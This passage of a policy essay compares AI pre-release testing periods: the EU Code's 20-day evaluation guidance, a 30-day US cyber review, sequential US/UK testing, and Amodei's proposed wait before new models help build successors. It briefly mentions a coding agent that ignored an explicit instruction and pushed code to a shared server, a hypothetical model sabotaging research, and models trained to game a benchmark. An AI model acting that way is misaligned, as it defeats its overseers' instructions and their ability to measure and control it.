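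The 20 days appear in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The Commission gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company could defend a shorter time for a familiar automated test, and a new method might need longer. Charnock and colleagues therefore overstate the rule when they write at one point that the Code *requires* this period.

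The time allowance covers the developer's own evaluation teams as well as outside ones. The appendix gives no starting date for the 20 days. The 20 days include designing and debugging tests, so a team could presumably do some of that work on an earlier checkpoint. Developers must also provide enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, which prevents some of the delays that rate limits cause.

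Twenty business days is a long time compared with the gaps between recent releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 28 days later, on March 5. A 20-business-day test of GPT-5.4 that started the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out would have taken up the whole gap. A developer can still release models that often by overlapping the work, but then it is nearly always testing something. Of the eight outside evaluations with comparable dates, only METR's work on GPT-5 lasted at least 20 business days.

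The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing:

- *The model is no riskier than an earlier one.* It must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also have no other reason to expect greater risk.
- *The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.* It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. When it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, it must also allow for the missing outside evidence.

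The first exception would suit a minor update, but hardly a new flagship model that the developer advertises as its most capable. A developer also probably can't use it to get from one flagship to the next through a series of small, untested improvements, because the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment.

Under the second exception, a company could follow the Code and still have no outside test. A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length would take eight weeks if the company waited until the model was finished to start. It could avoid the first four weeks by issuing the call during training.

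The Code also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses, such as after a set amount of training compute. These tests don't have to meet the appendix's standards, so the 20 days do not apply to every checkpoint.

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote one condition from it, "sufficient technical access" to examine whatever the evaluator is assessing, which does not specify a number of days. The condition could still affect the schedule. An evaluator that needs three weeks to reach a sound conclusion could refuse a three-day window as insufficient access, but the developer could then release the model without that evaluator.

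### How the American review works

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity, and its review of new models has five steps, set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
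2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

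The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, refers to companies sharing models before they reach the public. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does. If they had one for 30 days after a full government review, the government would have received it 60 days before the public did. With Claude Mythos, the partner stage lasted about two months, from April to June.

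A developer could also stay within the limit by giving the government much less than 30 days of access, such as two days. The order doesn't require developers to wait for the agencies' findings or fix any problems they identify. It also bars the government from using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

Since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify for the review. The EU Code covers biological and cyber risks, as well as loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation.

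### From 90 days to 30

Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the original draft of the order called for up to 90 days of government access, technology companies pushed for 14, and the final 30 was a compromise. Trump abandoned the 90-day draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An even earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory.

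The choice of review length mattered because developers release models often. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4. A 14-day review would take up 29% of such a gap and a 30-day review 61%. If reviews took 90 days and releases continued at that pace, the government would be examining two models from the same company most of the time.

Hürriyet Daily News cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president to argue that the order would hold back innovation and weaken the country in its competition with China. The companies were happier with the final version. Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

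Business customers may notice the delay too. In *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), TechTarget asks how the extra step might affect the timing of products companies plan to build on new models. The government review could add the full 30 days if it starts after the developer has finished everything else, but it need not add to the wait if it runs alongside the remaining work.

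### Is the review really voluntary?

A company can legally decline to take part, but it may not feel free to. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the open questions in late July, along with the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model. Anthropic has particular reason to be cautious because, when Trump signed the order, it was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that government involvement in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

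The government has also intervened without the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This possibility gives developers a reason to cooperate even when no rule requires it.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to develop the benchmark and work out the details of the arrangements with developers. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

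tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft and that the White House said it was also working with many other companies. The White House planned to share the criteria for covered models and the method for measuring cyber capabilities only with developers and researchers who needed them.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. The case for hiding how many days a model spent under review is weaker. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies usually get three days or 30.

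The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The article concedes that this would add time but considers the delay manageable. If the 30-day limit stayed, the extra step would have to fit inside it or happen before the access began.

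### American laws that count days differently

Before Trump's order, the federal government had relied mainly on agreements with individual companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US testing centre, had arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements provided no public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer. President Joe Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

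State laws are binding, but they regulate disclosure more than testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on written safety plans and incident reporting. Neither law sets a minimum testing time, but both set deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents. California generally gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

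A developer could therefore test a model for two days, say so in its report and still meet California's disclosure rules. The law might lengthen testing indirectly, since a company may not want to disclose such a short test. But system cards already disclose a good deal about testing, and most outside evaluations are still shorter than 20 business days.

The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill that would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft with a framework for security tests of frontier models. It also suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation.

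### Why the order of testing matters

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

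Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

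Testing the public Fable 5.1 would be a poor substitute because its stricter safeguards would hide much of what the institute wanted to measure. Two system cards earlier in the year had also credited the institute, but not its US counterpart, with finding vulnerabilities.

The reported request doesn't specify a number of days, but it can still add a lot to the schedule. Two reviews that start together take as long as the longer one, but if the second can't start until the first ends, the wait is the sum of both. The table shows hypothetical lengths in calendar days.

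| US review | UK review | Both start together | UK waits for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 14 | 28 | 28 | 42 |
| 30 | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| 30 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 90 | 28 | 90 | 118 |

A 30-day American review followed by a 28-day British one would take 58 days, nearly twice as long as running both at once. The wait could grow further if the British testers found a serious fault in their last week and the developer retrained the model, because the White House might want to examine the new checkpoint before the British testers did.

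Developers may keep the launch date and give later testers less time. Suppose a model is ready 35 days before launch and the US review takes 30 days. If the UK institute has to wait for that review to finish, it has five days to test the model instead of 35. The model then launches on schedule, but with less outside evidence about it.

Testing in sequence can give the owners of important computer systems time to repair any weaknesses the first reviewer finds before more people get the model. The second reviewer can also build on the first one's results, if the first shares them. But the British tests don't need the American results to begin. The delay comes from a security policy, so faster testing tools would reduce it only by shortening the US review.

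A developer could run the EU's 20-business-day review and the American 30-day review at the same time and finish both in 30 days, because the Code doesn't require evaluators to wait for US agencies.

### Enough people to use the time

Thirty days of access are useful only if someone is free to test the model. The Associated Press describes the US testing centre as tiny, and Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the lead on the benchmark, while the director of NIST has only a consulting role. The NSA is a far larger agency, but the number of people it will assign to this work is not public. The order also relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service says it does not make clear what resources agencies will have for the benchmark or which of them should do the technical work.

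The UK institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, and Business Standard calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Under the American request, the UK institute would go second, although it is the better-documented testing organisation.

The EU has had trouble with staffing too. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter said the Commission's AI Safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also urged the Commission to copy UK AISI's faster hiring and higher pay. In the EU, developers and outside evaluators do most of the testing, but officials still need enough expertise to judge the results.

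Reviews could pile up quickly. The average number of models under review at once is roughly the number of developers multiplied by the length of a review, divided by the time between one developer's models. Suppose five developers each produce a covered model every 49 days. The government would then be reviewing an average of 1.4 models at once if reviews took 14 days, about three if they took 30 days, and about nine if they took 90 days. If it had enough staff to examine only two at once, it could spend less than 20 days on each, even with 30 days of access.

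## What would a compulsory wait before new models do AI research achieve?

A compulsory wait would guarantee some time to study each new model before it helps build the next one. It would probably also delay the most powerful AI systems, but only by a few months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The safety benefit would depend on how testers used the extra time and whether anyone could block a model that failed.

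### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published the proposal on November 30, 2026. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. He treats it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or speeds up calculations on chips. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that no model can do this yet but that one may soon. He proposes the wait as a way to draw a line between the two ends.

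Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposed wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

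The wait is the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders with roughly employee-like access would check that safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
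4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* This is the waiting period.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also wants the government to be able to stop releases, training runs and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

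A compulsory wait before new models do AI research restricts the developer's own staff, who could keep using a new model if only its public release were delayed. As worded, Anthropic's rule would let the company sell a new model on the first day, but its researchers would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly distinguishes limits on using AI to automate AI research, which slow the growth of capabilities, from holding back a finished model from the public, which does not.

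### How 60 days becomes 126

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a compulsory wait using a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, by 126 days. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

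Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, published estimates for two earlier milestones the day before.

| Wait | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
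| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland says his figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the real delay could be shorter. The 14-day estimates assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor could reach the same milestones without any delay.

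By the same modelling, Anthropic's one-off six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### An illustration with six generations

An example with invented numbers helps explain why the total is longer than one wait but much shorter than one full wait per generation. The example is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model.

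Suppose a developer has just trained a new model that makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. Building the next generation would take 90 days if researchers used the new model from the first day. If they have to wait 60 days before using it, they can spend those days doing work with the old model that would have taken 40 days with the new one. The remaining work takes another 50 days with the new model, so the next generation takes 110 days in total, and the 60-day wait delays it by only 20 days.

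If the same thing happens for six generations, development takes 660 days instead of 540. The total delay is 120 days, which is twice the length of one wait and a third of the 360 days that six full waits would total.

In general, if a new model makes research *r* times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of *w* days delays each generation by

*w*(1 − 1/*r*)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. The more useful the new model is compared with the old one, the longer the delay.

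| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Total delay from 14-day waits | Total delay from 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 8 days | 33 days |
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 120 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days |
| 4 times | 63 days | 270 days |
| Research stops completely without the new model | 84 days | 360 days |

The total for 60-day waits at 1.5 times is close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days only by coincidence. In their simulation, the delay equalled about 2.1 waits under the 60-day rule and 2.6 under the 14-day rule, so making the wait about four times as long made the delay only about three times as long.

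The delay would be greater with larger jumps between models, more generations before the milestone, or a longer wait. Researchers could reduce it by preparing experiments for the new model during the wait, then running them all as soon as the wait ended. A developer could also try to make many small improvements that each fell below the legal threshold.

### Amodei's case for even a short wait

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The illustration supports the comparison in one respect, because a fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If a new model would otherwise arrive every 90 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the interval by 22%. If models would otherwise arrive every 30 days, the same wait lengthens the interval by more than 60%, to about 49 days, because researchers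 are always at least one model behind and sometimes two.

A compulsory wait also sets a minimum length for the fastest version of the loop, in which each new model helps build the next. If a model may not help build another until 60 days after its own training, six rounds of this take at least 360 days. With a 14-day wait, they take at least 84. Developers could still move faster by relying on older models, but then the newest model would not be designing its own successor. Amodei makes a similarly modest claim for the 14-day rule, saying that even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

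The other purpose is to give people time to study a model before it influences the next one. A 14-day wait would be a large improvement on the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview. It would include ten working days, as many as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, but too few for the 15-day example schedule that allowed for one fault in the tests.

A 60-day wait would allow much more testing. A 30-day government review could be followed by a 28-day evaluation. There would also be time for the laboratory sessions of the eight-week biology trial, but not for the analysis. Staff could use the new model for other work during the wait, and monitoring that work might reveal problems that a small test team had missed.

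Whether 60 days remains enough depends on how models change. An earlier proposal for a fixed wait, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), notes that problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory are harder to find in a short period. The proposed wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

### Too little delay to matter?

Gould and Bostock judge the proposal against Amodei's own aim. In his September essay, he argued that gaining "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. The 126-day delay from the proposed starting wait is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. Gould and Bostock's two results suggest that the delay would grow more slowly, so the wait would have to be longer. An agency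 with the power to lengthen the wait could in principle extend it that far.

Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. His assumptions are deliberately generous. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no ideas accumulate for later use, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. His 84 days is the bottom row of the illustration, and Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that.

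Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and he supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The objection is strongest if one shares his view that catastrophe is the likely outcome. Amodei instead thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he wants to keep a responsible company near the front, where it can influence the others. Waiting longer than competitors would make it harder to stay there.

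Lifland is more favourable. He welcomes waiting periods and thinks practising with 14 days is useful, but he wants a longer legal wait. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as control over when AI above a given capability is developed, and annawang quotes a much stricter rule from it, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Lifland also prefers direct limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks making risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, so a domestic wait of a few months could not do it alone.

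Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of the essay's underlying argument. He says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build powerful AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if that stopped being true. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. But he agrees that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm.

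### Competition at home and abroad

The opposite criticism is that a wait would set a developer back too far, because competitors would not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports reactions that contrasted Amodei's call for restraint with the pace of Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Unlike a law, Anthropic's voluntary rule does not apply to Google, which is a reason to expect Anthropic to keep its wait short.

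No US law would bind Chinese developers. In September, Amodei himself wrote that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests there is room for a modest wait. By public release dates, Chinese models trail the US frontier by about seven months, and the article adds two months because US companies keep their best models internal for longer. On these figures, if China did not slow down, a four-month US delay would leave a lead of roughly three to five months. The comparison is rough because the 126-day delay builds up over the whole path to superintelligence, and the lead may change along the way.

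Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat as well, because they train on the outputs of US models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. According to estimates that ChinaTalk cites, the largest US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but training on US outputs recovers about half of that. The article concludes that limits on automated research would shrink the lead but would be unlikely to eliminate it. It expects release delays to preserve the lead better, because they also delay the models that competitors copy. Amodei's wait lacks that advantage because it would let companies keep releasing new models.

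Better estimates may not settle the argument. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow slower development, and none had a clear answer. If people want the lead to be as large as possible, they will always think a wait gives up too much of it.

It is also hard to argue both that a four-month delay is too short to matter for safety and that it would be ruinous for competition, unless one thinks that a very small margin will decide the race or that safety needs years.

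### What happens on day 61?

A compulsory wait ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found. If testers discover on day 40 of a 60-day wait that a model sabotages research, someone still has to keep it out of use after day 60. The wait is therefore much more useful when combined with the power to block a model.

Some critics object to that power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects regulation aimed at large developers, which have many lawyers, to let those companies write the rules and keep out newcomers.

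A fixed wait is less open to this objection than a licence, because it leaves officials little to decide. But they would still decide which models were "significantly" more capable and whether to lengthen the wait. The US review of models for cyber risk already has a similar problem. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model would be contested but thinks government power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

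thezvi has the opposite worry, that the rules would have too little force. Large developers already test their models, he points out, and a company could satisfy a law on risk assessments without taking it seriously. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps its own policy alongside it. The same could happen with a wait. A company could leave a model idle for 60 days, run its usual one-week tests and comply fully. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what happens during the wait, such as giving evaluators access from the first day.

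### How could an outsider check?

Nobody can currently confirm from public information that Anthropic is observing its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent. The blogger's own agent ignored an instruction in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared server, which led the blogger to conclude that only a block in the software itself is reliable. A company could apply this lesson by having its systems refuse capability researchers' requests to the new model until the wait is over.

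An outsider also needs to know when the wait began. Developers save many checkpoints, and a company could call an early one unfinished while its researchers were already using it. annawang suggests starting the clock with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights. It would work like this:

1. The developer calculates the hash of a checkpoint and sends it to an auditor, who records the date. The weights themselves stay with the developer.
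2. For the length of the wait, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. They may continue to train it.
3. Once the wait ends, they may use it for other work.
4. To check, the auditor has the developer recalculate the hash of a model in use and compares it with the record. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so a newer checkpoint would not match.

The plan lets the developer train the next checkpoint. Blocking that as well would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and progress in methods would build up during the delay. annawang compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that a series of small steps still triggers the rule once they add up to a substantial gain. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

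A hash can prove that particular weights existed on a certain date, but not that nobody used them. To check whether anyone did, an auditor would need records of which staff and programs sent requests to the model, and some assurance that the records were complete. METR might be able to examine such records at Anthropic. OpenAI chooses what its embedded assessors receive, as thezvi describes, so they could fail to notice that the model was used on other systems.

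### Where does capability research end?

Even complete records would not settle every case, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts. Tech Trenches criticises the rule for this. The boundary is hard to draw even for an honest company:

- Reducing hallucination, one of the alignment failures in Anthropic's August study, also makes a model more useful.
- A scaffold that testers build for elicitation could make later models more capable too.
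- An engineer might use the new model to repair software that runs both safety tests and training.

Amodei's proposal sets a minimum age for the model, so nobody has to decide how much automation counts as recursive self-improvement. The exemption creates a similar problem, because someone must sort research by its aim. The sorting could matter a lot at Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code that staff add to the company's systems and METR has attributed much of the recent acceleration to AI.

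annawang's version has a clearer boundary because it bars all internal use except safety testing. An auditor could then treat any ordinary coding session with the new model as a violation. But safety researchers would also have to wait before using the new model in their own research. If newer models are much better at that work, a 90-day rule would keep safety teams on weaker tools for three months, just when they were trying to understand a more capable model. An alternative would be to keep Amodei's exemption but require a developer to register each exempt project before starting it, so that an embedded evaluator could later check whether the results had gone into training a more capable model.
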